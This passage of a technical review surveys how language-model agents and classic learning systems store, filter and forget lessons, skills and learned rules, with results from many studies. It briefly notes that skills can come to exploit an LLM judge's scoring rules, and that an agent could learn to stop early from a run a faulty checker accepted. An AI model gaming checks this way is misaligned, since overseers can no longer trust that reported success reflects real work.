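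The worst failure was on ALFWorld, where ExpeL's rules cut Llama's success rate from 29.3 to 7.2 percent. But the plain lesson memory raised Llama's success rate to 42.7 percent on the same tasks, and ExpeL helped Qwen and Gemma a great deal there. Stored lessons usually helped, but less than the runs they came from. Averaged over all nine rows, the agents succeeded 41 percent of the time with no memory, 49 percent with stored lessons and 53.5 percent with stored runs.

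Adding lessons to the runs lowered success in seven rows. The agents had a fixed amount of context for each task, so lessons may have displaced more useful runs. Such interference, like the crowding in large skill libraries, could happen even if every lesson were correct.

### Does the error reproduce?

Wang and colleagues also compared two versions of their system that wrote guidance in the same way, but one discarded it after use and the other stored it for later tasks. With Llama on ALFWorld, the success rate was 54.7 percent with discarding and 26.7 percent with storing. In the other three comparisons, discarding was better by 3.3 to 12.3 points. This is good evidence that storing the guidance did harm, but not that the harm came from reproducing old errors.

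Stored lessons can hurt performance even without a loop. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues gave Anti-Persistence a permanent set of WebShop lessons that GPT-5.5 had screened. The agent could not change these lessons or add to them, but its success rate still fell from 56 to 44 percent.

To check whether harmful lessons lead to more harmful lessons, they traced which stored lessons the agent had seen during the runs that produced each new one. They flagged a lesson if success was at least 5 points lower on the test tasks that retrieved it than on the others. In most of the six settings they examined, a new lesson was more likely to be flagged if the agent had seen a flagged lesson during those runs. The largest difference was 55 percentage points, for Llama on ALFWorld.

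This is only an association, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the audit cannot establish cause. If a parent and its descendant both concern a difficult kind of task, the agent will retrieve both on tasks it tends to fail, and both will look harmful even if they are correct. A lesson could also be flagged after only three retrievals, and they don't report how many lessons were in each group.

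A direct test would plant a known wrong rule in one copy of an agent's memory, delete it after some tasks, and compare how often the rule reappears there and in an untouched copy. Wang and colleagues planted wrong rules in a small test of 30 tasks in phone-style apps, but measured only their immediate effect. The agent completed 23 percent of tasks with no rules, 40 percent with correct rules and 20 percent with wrong ones. Because the wrong rules reduced the total by only about one task compared with no rules, this model may not have followed many of them.

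Anti-Persistence might not pass the direct test either. Discarding the guidance prevents the agent from reading it again, but the run that followed the guidance stays in memory. In the expense example, the agent would still have successful claims with needless conversions, and the model could infer the same rule from them each time.

### Memories that worsen as agents update them

In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) removed one source of error by giving the model correct solutions to learn from. They used ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second.

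GPT-5.4 had solved all 19 puzzles in one test without memory. It then went through the puzzles ten times, updating a set of written lessons after each puzzle, and with those lessons it solved only 10. When it instead wrote its lessons from all the puzzles at once, it still solved every one, so the drop was not just due to choosing puzzles it had first solved by luck. In a larger test with 33 puzzles and ten repetitions, average success fell from 58.5 percent without memory to 38.5 percent after ten passes.

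Using stronger models and giving them more control over their memories did not prevent the decline. Zhang and colleagues let four models inspect, revise and delete their own memories as they worked through a stream of puzzles. GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent without memory, peaked at 80 percent with it and ended at 68 percent. DeepSeek V4 Pro started at 28 percent without memory, peaked at 40 percent and ended at 18 percent. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40 percent without memory to 58 percent, then fell to 48 percent. Each test used only 50 puzzles, so chance probably inflated the peaks a little.

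One of their experiments addresses whether old lessons corrupt new ones. In both conditions, GPT-5.4 wrote lessons from the same puzzles in the same order, and could add lessons but not change existing ones. Its later success rate was 70 percent when its earlier lessons were hidden while it wrote, and 50 percent when it could see them. Letting it rewrite old entries, which also loses information, lowered the rate to 43 percent. Seeing earlier lessons therefore made the memory worse, though not necessarily by passing on errors. The model may have written less because earlier lessons already seemed to cover a point.

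*KEEPER* (2026) describes a similar problem, which it calls self-consistency bias, in which a false claim survives because the model carries it over each time it rewrites its memory. Together with the AgentDriver experiment, these results support two links of the loop, namely that mistaken runs cause more mistaken runs and that earlier lessons can spoil later ones. The step that makes deletion difficult, in which a bad lesson leads to a new bad lesson through the agent's own behaviour, is still supported mainly by the association that Wang and colleagues found.

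Many lessons also go wrong because they are too broad. In *When Should Agents Remember?*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) had an agent write a lesson after each task and tested it on related tasks. Lessons often helped on the kind of task they were meant for but hurt performance on tasks that only looked similar, and the broadest lessons did the most harm. Narrowing them often kept the benefit and reduced the harm. For example, if the expense agent's lesson had been "convert to dollars when filing for the New York office", the agent would at least have avoided the Paris error.

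Sometimes a single entry is clearly the cause of poor performance. In WebShop, Zhang and colleagues raised the agent's success rate by deleting one stored workflow, which had led it to keep clicking to the next page of results instead of buying something.

### When distilled lessons help

Other studies found that storing lessons from past runs helps agents more than storing the runs themselves. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that writes up to three short lessons after each run, whether it succeeded or failed. Before a new task, the agent retrieves only the lessons from the most similar past task, and at each step it first discusses whether to use them. On 684 web-browsing tasks, this raised three models' success rates by 4.6 to 8.3 percentage points over no memory, while storing raw runs raised them by only 0.9 to 1.6 points. On software problems from real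 repositories, the lessons raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate from 54.0 to 57.4 percent.

In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents memories from benchmarks other than the one being tested. GPT-5-mini's average score over six benchmarks rose from 52.3 to 53.4 percent when the memories were raw records of runs, and to 56.0 percent when they were general lessons. On command-line tasks, raw records lowered its score from 31.5 to 27.0 percent, while general lessons raised it to 36.0 percent. The gains are small, and some depend on very few tasks.

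| Study | Where the memories came from | No memory | Runs | Lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues, web tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Earlier tasks on the same sites | 40.5 | 42.1 | 48.8 |
| Kim and colleagues, coding, GPT-5-mini | Other benchmarks | 52.3 | 53.4 | 56.0 |
| Wang and colleagues, average of nine settings | Same kinds of task | 40.6 | 53.5 | 49.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues, ALFWorld, GPT-5.4 mini | Same kinds of task | 54 | 90 | 58 to 79 |

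The difference depends partly on how closely old tasks match new ones. ALFWorld has only six kinds of household task, so a stored run for cleaning a mug is nearly a template for cleaning a plate. A run from a different coding benchmark contains many file names and commands that don't apply, while a lesson such as "run the tests before you submit" still applies. This doesn't explain the web results, where the old tasks came from the same sites. Web runs are long and cluttered, and the agent saw only one at a time, whereas Wang and colleagues' agents saw up to five.

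How an agent maintains its lessons matters too. ReasoningBank writes new lessons from each run separately and never revises the old ones. Zhang and colleagues found that lessons worked best under similar conditions, though raw solutions still did better, at 76.6 percent. Lee and colleagues also had a model write lessons once from each run and never revise them. Average success over eight sets of tasks was 79.5 percent with no memory, 87.0 percent with the lessons, and 90.2 percent when the agent could also look up the run behind each lesson. Since all the runs came from an agent without memory, no mistaken lesson could have shaped them, so this result gives little evidence of how well such a memory would hold up after many rounds of learning from runs that used it.

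ReasoningBank did run in a loop, and mistaken judgments did it little harm. It uses a language model to judge which runs succeeded, and on the shopping tasks that model was right only 72.7 percent of the time. When the researchers simulated judges that were right 70 to 90 percent of the time, the agent's success rate hardly changed. Xiong and colleagues' agents were much more sensitive to the quality of the judge. One possible reason is that they were given past runs to imitate, while ReasoningBank's agent had to consider whether each piece of advice applied.

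Agents may also pay less attention to lessons than to raw records of past runs. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) reports that agents consistently relied on the raw records but often overlooked or misread condensed lessons. That would limit how much a lesson can harm or help performance.

Some failures that seem to be caused by memory happen by chance. Lee and colleagues found that an agent rerun without memory failed 9.7 percent of the tasks it usually solved, compared with 6.5 percent when it had stored lessons. They also used a language model to examine 355 cases from five memory systems in which an agent with memory failed a task it had solved three times without. The model traced 52 percent of these failures to something in memory that the agent had followed, and judged the stored item to be wrong in 20 percent. In the other cases it traced to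 memory, the agent had applied a sound item to the wrong task, misused it or overlooked a better one.

The quality of a lesson also depends on how varied the runs behind it are. *Evidence Over Plans* (2026) compared skills distilled from runs that kept refining one approach with skills from runs that tried different ones. The skills from varied runs helped nearly all the models more, and the skills from runs that refined one approach made several models perform worse than they did with no skill. In the expense example, a few claims filed in euros with a receipt would have shown that the conversion was unnecessary, but an agent that copies its earlier runs seldom files such a claim.

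## Filtering at storage and at use

The expense agent that wrongly concluded that claims must be in dollars could have avoided the problem by filing more varied claims to learn from, ignoring the currency when it looked for the cause, not storing the rule, deleting it later, or not applying it when filing for Paris. Markovitch and Scott call a procedure that makes any of these choices a filter, and they distinguish five kinds by where they act between an experience and the solution of a later problem.

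| Filter (their term) | What it selects | Information available | Information missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience (selective experience) | Problems to learn from | The problems on offer and the system's present knowledge | What the system will learn from them |
| Attention (selective attention) | Parts of an experience to examine | The record of the experience | Whether the resulting knowledge will be correct or redundant |
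| Storage (selective acquisition) | New elements to store | The element and the experience behind it | How often the system will use it, and how it will interact with other elements |
| Retention (selective retention) | Stored elements to keep | How the element has performed alongside the others | Which problem comes next |
| Use (selective utilization) | Stored elements to use now | The present problem, and records of earlier ones | How the present problem will turn out |

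The later a filter acts, the more information it has, but the system has also spent more effort on harmful knowledge by then.

### Choosing experiences and features

An experience filter mainly keeps a system from spending effort on problems it would learn nothing from. For example, ID3, a program that builds decision trees, tries its current tree on new examples and adds only the ones it gets wrong to its training set. In 1989, Ruff and Dietterich compared five ways for a classification program to choose its experiments. The best was to pick the experiment that came closest to ruling out half of the remaining hypotheses. Picking any experiment that would rule out at least one hypothesis did almost as well and took far less computation.

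An experience filter can also keep out irrelevant knowledge. In normal operation, LASSY generated its own practice questions, modelled on those users had asked before. But it could not predict which of the resulting lemmas would be harmfully redundant, because they did not exist yet.

Attention filters select the parts of a complicated experience that seem worth learning from. PRODIGY scanned the record of each search for choices to explain and skipped those that seemed unlikely to yield a useful rule. An agent that files expense claims might ignore the time of day it files them. This saves effort, but if the finance system rejects all claims that arrive after five o'clock, the agent would miss the cause of the rejections.

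### Storing only the misclassified examples

A storage filter is the first filter that can examine the knowledge itself. It takes little computation because it usually runs once per element, and it can remove a bad element before the system wastes time using it. But it has to judge an element without seeing it in use. In LASSY, rejecting lemmas that had been easy to prove never made the program much faster than it was without lemmas. Markovitch and Scott conclude that in most systems a storage filter should reject only the obviously harmful elements and leave the rest to later filters.

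IB4, which Aha, Kibler and Albert described in 1991, classifies a new case by comparing it with stored examples. It stores only the examples it would have misclassified, because those it already classifies correctly add little. This keeps the store small.

Storing only the examples that the program gets wrong also retains a disproportionate share of mislabelled examples, because a correct prediction counts as a mistake when the label is wrong. Suppose there are two categories, 50 of 1,000 examples have the wrong label, and the program recognizes the true category 95 percent of the time. It will store about 48 of the 950 correctly labelled examples and about 48 of the 50 mislabelled ones. About half of the stored examples will therefore be mislabelled, compared with 5 percent of the original 1,000.

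IB4 stores examples provisionally. It records how often each stored example classifies new cases correctly, and doesn't use a new example to make decisions until that record is statistically good. It discards examples whose record is bad.

### Checking that the task succeeded

*A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) lists several kinds of admission test that language-model agents use: unit tests in an isolated environment, review by a second language model, formal proofs of safety properties and approval by a person. Running a skill catches code that crashes, but not a procedure that runs without errors and gives bad advice. A language model can judge the advice, but *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) warns that the model's standards may drift and that skills can come to exploit its scoring rules.

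A common test is whether the task that produced the skill succeeded. *Learning by Doing* (2026) describes a system that writes skills only from successes that pass a strong check. On three benchmarks, the skills raised every tested model's pass rate, by 4.5 to 18.8 percentage points, although they also caused a few failures. The gain was largest on tasks that the teacher agent, whose runs supplied the skills, had solved. It is still unclear whether the skills help as much on new tasks.

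Even an official success label can be wrong. *Hippo* (2026) describes a task whose reference answer was "N/A". The agent looked at one list of projects, did not finish checking the user's contributions, and returned an empty answer, which the benchmark's checker accepted. A second judge, a language model, labelled the success a fluke. An agent that stored this run as a success might learn to stop early.

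*MemGuard* (2026) labels each run a success, a failure or uncertain. When the first check is inconclusive, the system checks the run twice more, focusing once on the evidence and once on the risks. The checker uses only what the agent could observe, such as error messages and public tests, so the method doesn't depend on correct answers that a deployed agent wouldn't have.

A successful run can also lead to a memory that does not follow from it. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, had language models check 391 memories written from long conversations and found that the conversations did not support 78 of them. Such a memory may combine true facts into a stronger claim. For example, if a user moved to Boston and started a new job, the memory may state that the user moved for the job.

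One checker, Qwen3-30B, accepted 90.4 percent of the supported memories and 84.6 percent of the unsupported ones. It was nearly useless as a filter, because unsupported memories made up 20 percent of the candidates and 19 percent of those it accepted. Giving the checker more of the conversation and having it check every relation in each memory lowered that share only to about 17 percent.

A checker can also be too strict. When another model, Gemma-4-31B, saw only the passages that a memory cited, it rejected 42 percent of the valid memories whose citations were incomplete. When it saw more of the conversation, it rejected 4.5 percent of these. Liu and Zhao found that a distorted memory or a missing one could worsen later answers, so both kinds of error can matter.

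*Darwinian Memory* (2026) models how such errors accumulate. In its model, the long-run share of good memories depends on how often the agent fails and on the ratio of mistakes the checker misses to mistakes it catches. A modest improvement in the checker, from catching 80 percent of mistakes to catching 90 percent, more than halves this ratio, from 0.25 to 0.11.

A test used to filter memory also favors whatever it measures. *Where Self-Evolving Memory Systems Lose Their Gains* (2026) followed a memory system through fifteen rounds of revision. When the system kept the versions whose answers shared the most words with the right answers, the word-overlap score rose by 5.7 points, but accuracy as judged by a language model rose by only 0.3. When the system chose versions by the language model's judgments instead, accuracy rose by 5.6 points.

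### Holding a lesson on trial

Tang and colleagues test a lesson before storing it, which gives the storage filter some of the information it normally lacks. The agent restates the lesson as a hypothesis that specifies when it applies, what to do differently, what result to expect, and how to check for it. It then attempts three sets of test cases with and without the lesson.

For the dollar rule, one set would contain similar claims that the rule should help with. Another would contain claims chosen to break it, such as one for the Paris office. The third would contain old claims the agent already handles correctly. The agent stores the lesson only if the average gain on the first set is large enough, few cases in the second set fail, and the average loss on the third set is small. If the failures cluster in one kind of case, the agent may narrow the lesson's conditions once and test it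 again. Otherwise it rejects the lesson.

With this procedure, 3.6 percent of the lessons that agents stored were harmful, and lessons failed 5.0 percent of the tests designed to break them. But the test now takes more computation, because the agent has to attempt every case both ways, and each case needs an automatic check of the result. The dollar rule would also still pass if no case included an office that refuses dollars.

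### Withholding instead of deleting

Some elements help on one problem and hurt on the next. Consider a note that raises an agent's chance of success by 20 percentage points on half of its tasks and lowers it by 20 on the other half. Its utility is zero, so a retention filter might as well delete it. If the agent could tell the two kinds of task apart, the same note would add 10 points on average. With a filter that is right a fraction *a* of the time, the average gain is

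10*a* − 10(1 − *a*) = 20*a* − 10 points.

A filter that is right three times in four gains 5 points, and any filter that is right more than half the time gains something. But the filter runs on every problem, so it has to save more effort than it uses. LASSY's filter, which switched off lemmas for goals that were likely to fail, needed only one table look-up per goal.

Mooney (1989), in *The Effect of Rule Use on the Utility of Explanation-Based Learning*, studied an even simpler filter. His program, EGGS, used a learned rule only if it solved the whole problem, never to prove a subgoal. Markovitch and Scott call this crude but surprisingly effective. For example, with 100 learned rules and a search that produces 1,000 subgoals, trying every rule on every subgoal takes 100,000 tests, while trying each rule only on the original problem takes 100. The program can't use learned rules to save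 work on parts of a problem, but useless rules can no longer slow it down at every step.

Protos, a program by Porter, Bareiss and Holte, classifies a new case by comparing it with earlier ones. Its filter affected accuracy instead of speed. Protos considers only the stored cases most likely to give the right classification. It chooses them using each stored case's record of past success and learned associations, called remindings, between features and categories or particular cases. For example, a rash might count in favour of measles and against a broken wrist.

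Disabling this filter cut the program's accuracy from 100 to 58 percent. So accuracy with the same store can depend heavily on which entries the program consults. The drop would probably be smaller in a program that wasn't designed around such a filter.

Similarity alone does not provide this protection. *Beyond Context Windows* (2026) tested an agent that remembers which datasets were useful for earlier questions. The words "vehicle type" could call up a memory about vehicle profiles when the task was to analyse injuries. In all three domains tested, search results were worse with a similar memory from the wrong family of tasks than with no memory.

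### Repairing a rule or restricting it

When a stored rule does harm, the agent therefore has to work out whether the rule is wrong or was applied in the wrong situation. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (Hao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents DiscernMem, a system that makes this distinction for teams of language-model agents. Each rule belongs to one agent and has separate lists of conditions for using and avoiding it. After a task, the system replays the task once with only the rule being checked and once with no rules. If the rule lowered the score, a language model checks whether the situation met the rule's conditions. If it didn't, the system can add a condition for avoiding the rule. Otherwise, the model looks for a defect in the rule and proposes a repair, which the system tests on this task and some earlier ones.

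In one case, the team's critic had a rule to keep only the main director when a film listed several. When the team then had to name the composer of *Step Across the Border*, the critic treated the correct answer, Fred Frith, as a wrong director and rejected it. DiscernMem left the rule unchanged, and the rule helped with later questions about directors.

Another rule allowed an agent to drop a ball only if it was carrying the ball and the target location was "reachable and valid". The agent was never told whether a location was valid, so it kept picking up and dropping the same ball. DiscernMem deleted the impossible condition from the rule, since narrowing the rule's scope would not have helped.

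On 60 planning problems, one team scored 29.2 with DiscernMem, compared with a published score of 16.4 for the team without memory. When Hao and colleagues ran their own system with its memories switched off, it scored 26.4, so the memories themselves account for only about 3 of the roughly 13 points. A version that stored every proposed rule without checking for duplicates scored 23.8, worse than using no memories. Each score comes from a single run, so these differences are only suggestive.

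DiscernMem's restrictions can also become too broad. The system never removes a condition for avoiding a rule, and such a condition overrides any later evidence that the rule would have helped.

### SELM

*SELM* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) describes a system that filters a skill library at both storage and use. The system changes only the library, not the language model's weights. Each skill has a confidence score and a utility score. The confidence score goes up or down by one when a language model reviewing past runs votes for or against the skill. The utility score, *u*, tracks how well tasks have gone when the agent had the skill.

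For each task, SELM considers only the skills filed under the task's category or marked as general. It ranks them by

0.4 × relevance + 0.6 × *u*

and puts the top three into the agent's context. A skill with relevance 0.9 and utility 0.2 scores 0.48, so it loses to a skill with relevance 0.6 and utility 0.7, which scores 0.66.

After a batch of tasks, SELM updates the utility of each skill it used:

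new *u* = 0.6 × old *u* + 0.4 × average reward on those tasks.

If a skill's utility was 0.5 and the tasks that used it earned an average reward of 0.2, its utility falls to 0.38.

SELM decides what to change in the library by examining the runs whose reward differed most from the average utility their skills had before the update, since these runs conflict most with its earlier scores. A language model analyses them one category at a time so that lessons from one kind of task do not overwrite skills for another. From these analyses, it proposes up to five new skills and three edits, along with votes and deletions.

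Before storing proposed changes, SELM tests the changed library on a separate set of tasks and keeps the changes only if the average score rises. It also retires skills whose utility or confidence falls too low. A retired skill cannot return under the same name, but the same advice could return under a different one.

The table shows how Claude Opus 4.6 did on spreadsheet tasks when Hu and colleagues removed parts of the system.

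| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Full SELM | 56.5 |
| Utility ignored in retrieval | 49.2 |
| No utility score at all | 46.3 |
| No test before accepting changes | 42.5 |
| No skills (from the main comparison) | 44.3 |

Performance fell by 7.3 points when retrieval ignored the utility score and by 10.2 points when the score was removed altogether, so most of the score's benefit came from choosing which skills to use. Without the test before storage, the agent did slightly worse than with no library.

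SELM's utility score, like SkillForge's, does not isolate a skill's effect. Comparing skills mostly within one category may reduce the problem, because the tasks are then more alike in difficulty. The test before storage comes closer to utility in Markovitch and Scott's sense, since it compares two libraries on the same tasks. But it accepts or rejects a whole batch of changes, so a harmful skill can get in alongside several good ones.

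A smaller model, Qwen3-30B, gives a glimpse of how the library develops. Its accuracy on the selection tasks stayed at 17.5 percent while the library grew from five skills to ten. It rose to 30.0 percent in the next round, when SELM added two skills and voted against four. (By SELM's own rule, the first five additions should not have got in, because accuracy did not improve.)

### Learning when to consult memory

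SELM always looks for skills to load. An agent can also learn not to search its memory when it already knows what to do. In *Ask Only When Needed*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to treat a memory search as one of its possible actions. When the agent searches its memory during training, the system rewinds the task to that moment and makes the agent continue without that search. The agent earns a bonus if the run with the search scored higher or finished sooner, and an equal penalty if it did worse. This applies Markovitch and Scott's comparison to a single decision to search rather than to a stored element.

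On simulated science experiments, the agent succeeded 73.5 percent of the time and took 18 rounds on average. A similarly trained agent that automatically received stored reflections succeeded 55.5 percent of the time and took 28 rounds. On household tasks, the gap in success rates was smaller, at 71.3 percent versus 67.2 percent.

Only part of the improvement comes from learning when to search. In a version with weights frozen during testing, removing the bonus and penalty from training lowered success on the science tasks from 70.5 to 65.0 percent, and replacing the structured memory with plain reflections lowered it to 62.5. Cai and colleagues also rely on rewinding a task exactly to find out what would have happened otherwise, which is possible in a simulator but not after an agent has sent a real expense claim.

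*Memory as a Controlled Process* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes MemCon, a controller that works on top of an existing memory store and avoids rewinding. MemCon can fetch more or fewer items, insert a plan from an earlier success, search again with a different query, tidy the store, or skip memory for a step. It keeps a table of how well each choice has worked in each kind of situation, such as early in a task or when the agent is repeating itself. Like Anti-Persistence, it favours choices it has rarely tried. Looking up the table requires no extra language model calls.

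In one agent framework, GPT-4.1-mini completed 43.3 percent of household tasks with no memory, 59.7 percent with a memory store called G-Memory, and 67.9 percent when MemCon controlled that store. On trivia questions, G-Memory alone lowered accuracy from 69.5 to 66.5 percent, while adding MemCon raised it to 71.5 percent. Across six benchmarks, MemCon also reduced the amount of text the model had to read by 11 to 24 percent, depending on the framework.

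It is less clear that MemCon adapted to the state of each task. In the question-answering tests, the controller received the same task-progress values throughout, so it could not have detected that an agent was stuck.

### Choosing a filter for a symptom

Markovitch and Scott argue that a crude filter at the right stage is likely to work much better than a sophisticated one at the wrong stage. If every filter tried at one stage fails, the harm may depend on information not available at that stage, as it did in LASSY. Here are four ways an expense agent's memory might go wrong, with the filter that could in principle remove each problem.

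| Symptom | Where the harm shows | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| Practice runs produce notes about a form that nobody files any more | In the mix of claims the agent receives | Experience |
| A blank claim passed a faulty check, and the agent stored its steps as a successful procedure | In the run itself | Storage |
| Forty correct notes on hotel bills crowd out the only note on mileage | In records of how the agent uses the whole store | Retention |
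| "Convert to dollars" is right for the Houston office and wrong for Paris | In the claim at hand | Use |

Other filters can sometimes address the same problem, but with greater drawbacks. A retention filter would eventually detect that the agent never uses the notes about the old form, but only after the agent had spent time writing and storing them. A storage filter could reject the fortieth hotel note as a near-duplicate if it compared each new note with the ones already stored. Deleting the dollar note would fix the Paris claims but cause errors in the Houston ones.

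## Rules for deciding what to forget

Forgetting means removing an element after the system has had a chance to use it, so a system that forgets can take more risks with what it stores. DIDO, an exploratory program by Markovitch and Scott, formed rules about its surroundings from very little evidence and soon removed the wrong ones. It therefore quickly formed a rough picture of a new domain, which it could refine afterwards.

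A system that forgets selectively has to record how it uses each element. Most such systems then score each element separately and delete those with the worst scores.

### Six signals

The score can depend on an element's age, how often or how recently the system used it, how much effort it seems to save, how often the system failed while using it, and whether another element does the same job. These signals often conflict. Suppose an expense agent has five notes and has to delete one.

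| Note | Claims since stored | Times used | Claims since last use | Minutes saved per use | Failures when used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Attach a receipt | 900 | 300 | 2 | 1 | 5% |
| B. Add a budget code in December | 700 | 12 | 320 | 30 | 8% |
| C. Convert amounts to dollars | 200 | 60 | 3 | 2 | 40% |
| D. File visa fees under "travel documents" | 400 | 3 | 20 | 5 | 0% |
| E. Scan the receipt and attach it | 150 | 40 | 5 | 1 | 5% |

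A rule that deletes the oldest note removes A, which the agent uses on a third of its claims. Deleting the least used note removes D, and deleting the note that has gone unused longest removes B. But B has saved 360 minutes in total, more than any other note, and the agent will need it again next December.

Estimated savings are a better guide if the estimates are right. Minton's formula combines them with frequency of use and match cost. Here D has the lowest total saving, at 15 minutes. But the estimate for E is misleading because A would have saved the same 40 minutes.

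A rule based on failures removes C. Xiong and colleagues tested such a rule, history-based deletion, on agent memories, and it helped only when the agent could judge its results reliably. Even with perfect judgments, C might have a bad record because claims in foreign currencies are harder.

A rule that deletes redundant notes removes E, and almost nothing is lost because A remains. The agent has to compare the notes' contents, which takes more work than counting how often each note is used, and it must keep at least one of the two.

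### Making room in a full store

One of the oldest rules is to forget what is used least. Samuel's 1959 checkers program learned partly by saving board positions. Because its memory was small, it tracked how often it used each position and discarded the least used to make room for new ones.

*Forgetting Bad Behavior* describes a case-based robot that steers by looking up earlier cases that resemble its sensor readings. When its library is full and it meets a situation unlike any stored case, it removes a stored case. The rules for choosing which case to remove included frequency of use and spreading activation, in which activity in one item also raises the scores of related items. Such rules significantly improved the robot's navigation.

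### Activation-based forgetting in Soar

An early forgetting scheme for Soar deleted learned rules that had gone unused for too long. A later one combines recency and frequency in a score called base-level activation, which comes from a theory of human memory:

*B* = ln(*t*<sub>1</sub><sup>−*d*</sup> + *t*<sub>2</sub><sup>−*d*</sup> + … + *t*<sub>*n*</sub><sup>−*d*</sup>).

Here *t*<sub>1</sub> to *t*<sub>*n*</sub> are the times since each of the element's *n* uses, and *d*, commonly 0.5, sets how fast the effect of each use fades. Soar can delete an element once its activation falls below a threshold.

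Suppose Soar used one rule once, 4 decisions ago, and another rule four times, all about 100 decisions ago. The first rule has the higher activation, ln 0.5 = −0.69 compared with ln 0.4 = −0.92. If Soar uses neither for another 96 decisions, their activations fall to −2.30 and −1.25. With a threshold of −2, Soar would delete the rule it had used once and keep the other. At that threshold, Soar would keep a rule for about 55 decisions after a single use and about 870 after four uses close together.

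Nate Derbinsky and John Laird added a second condition, that Soar should delete only what it can probably recover. Derbinsky presented the work at the cognitive modelling conference ICCM in 2012. *Extending Semantic and Episodic Memory to Support Robust Decision Making* (Laird, 2013) describes using the same algorithms for two of Soar's memories.

Soar can forget knowledge from both working memory and procedural memory. It can drop a fact about the current situation from working memory if long-term memory has a copy. It can delete a chunk, a rule it learned by resolving an impasse, from procedural memory because the same impasse would lead it to build the chunk again. But it keeps rules whose values it has adjusted by reinforcement learning, since those values summarize past rewards and reasoning alone cannot restore them.

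Derbinsky describes tests on a mobile robot and on Liar's Dice, a bluffing game in which players bid on dice they can't all see. Forgetting helped Soar respond quickly as its knowledge grew, without making it less competent at the tasks. The second condition matters for the robot, which can drop the details of a distant room from working memory only because it can look them up again if it goes back.

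If keeping a chunk adds 1 millisecond to each decision and rebuilding it after deletion takes 2 seconds, deleting it saves time only if Soar won't need it for at least 2,000 decisions. Soar uses the chunk's activation to guess when it will next need the chunk.

*Memory Formation, Consolidation, and Forgetting in Learning Agents* (Subagdja, Wang and colleagues, 2012) uses a simpler score for a character in the shooting game *Unreal Tournament*. Each memory has a strength *S* between 0 and 1. Using the memory raises its strength to *S* + (1 − *S*)*r*, and every step without use lowers it to *S*(1 − *δ*). With *r* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0.1, one use raises a strength of 0.5 to 0.75, and ten steps without use then lower it to 0.26. The character replayed its episodes to learn general facts, such as which weapon works at which distance, and forgot the episodes it rarely accessed.

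Moderate forgetting sometimes made the character play better than perfect memory did. According to Subagdja and colleagues, this happened because forgetting removed wrong and outdated records before the character could learn from them.

### Deleting clauses in SAT solvers

Forgetting is routine in SAT solvers, programs that engineers use for tasks such as checking chip designs and software. A SAT problem consists of true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of several conditions to hold. The solver has to find values that satisfy every clause or prove that none exist.

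A modern solver guesses a value for one variable, works out which other values follow, and repeats. When it reaches a contradiction, it finds the combination of values that caused it and stores a new clause ruling that combination out. Suppose a solver is planning a rota. It guesses that Ana works on Monday, makes several unrelated guesses, and then guesses that Ben is off on Tuesday. The rules now require Carla to both work and be off on Tuesday. If only the guesses about Ana and Ben caused this contradiction, the solver learns the clause "Ana is off on Monday, or Ben works on Tuesday". It never has to try that combination again, whatever it guesses about everyone else.

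The clauses a SAT solver learns are redundant, because they follow from the original ones. Deleting a learned clause therefore cannot make the answer wrong, though the solver may have to learn it again. A solver can learn thousands of clauses per second and millions in a run. Each time it sets a variable, it has to check clauses that might now force the value of another, and this checking usually takes most of its running time. A solver that kept every clause would become slower and slower and eventually run out of memory.

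Earlier solvers ranked clauses mainly by length or by how often each had recently been involved in contradictions. In 2009 Gilles Audemard and Laurent Simon introduced Glucose, which uses a score called literal block distance (LBD). A guess and all the values that follow from it form a block. The LBD of a clause is the number of different blocks its variables belong to when the solver learns it. A clause with ten variables from two blocks has an LBD of 2, while a clause with four variables from four blocks has an LBD of 4.

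Low scores are better because variables in the same block tend to get their values together, so a clause that spans few blocks is likely to become useful after only a few guesses. The solver can also compute the score immediately, without tracking how often it uses the clause, and can lower the score later if the variables fall into fewer blocks.

Glucose periodically ranks its learned clauses and deletes the worse half, but it always keeps those with an LBD of 2. It ranks the remaining clauses again each time, so it eventually deletes most of them. In the second phase of the 2011 SAT competition, Glucose learned about 973 million clauses across all its runs and deleted about 909 million, or 93 percent. It placed first on problems from practical applications in the ranking by processor time.

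Glucose's win doesn't show how much its deletion rule contributed, because the solver also uses LBD to decide when to restart its search. Jabbour, Lonlac and colleagues compared deletion rules more directly in *Revisiting the Learned Clauses Database Reduction Strategies* (2014). They kept short clauses and deleted longer ones at random, which did better than deletion by LBD on problems from a SAT competition. Deleting many clauses is clearly worthwhile, but a solver may not need a very accurate way of choosing them.

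Current solvers often divide their clauses into tiers. CaDiCaL and Kissat, for example, permanently keep the clauses with the lowest LBD, keep those in a middle group only if the solver has used them recently, and regularly delete a large part of the rest. They thus combine LBD, which predicts how useful a clause will be, with evidence that the solver has used it.

### SkillOps

A language-model agent can't delete skills as freely as a SAT solver deletes clauses, because it may be unable to rewrite a lost skill. *SkillOps* (Song, Pu and Zhao, 2026) therefore treats deletion as one part of maintaining a skill library. It describes each skill by when it applies, what it does, what it produces, how to check the result, and how it is known to fail, then scores five aspects of the skill's health.

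| Aspect | What SkillOps measures | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | Share of recent calls that used the skill successfully | Retire |
| Redundancy | Size of the group of skills that do the same thing | Merge |
| Compatibility | Share of linked skills whose outputs and inputs fit together | Add a converter |
| Failure risk | Share of runs in which the skill fails | Repair |
| Validation gap | Whether the skill lacks a check on its result | Add a check |

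The overall score averages the five aspects with equal weight, after reversing the three where a high value is bad. For example, a skill with a utility of 0.4, redundancy of 0.2, full compatibility, a failure risk of 0.3 and no check scores (0.4 + 0.8 + 1 + 0.7 + 0)/5 = 0.58. "Utility" here is a success rate, whereas Markovitch and Scott use the word to mean the change in performance.

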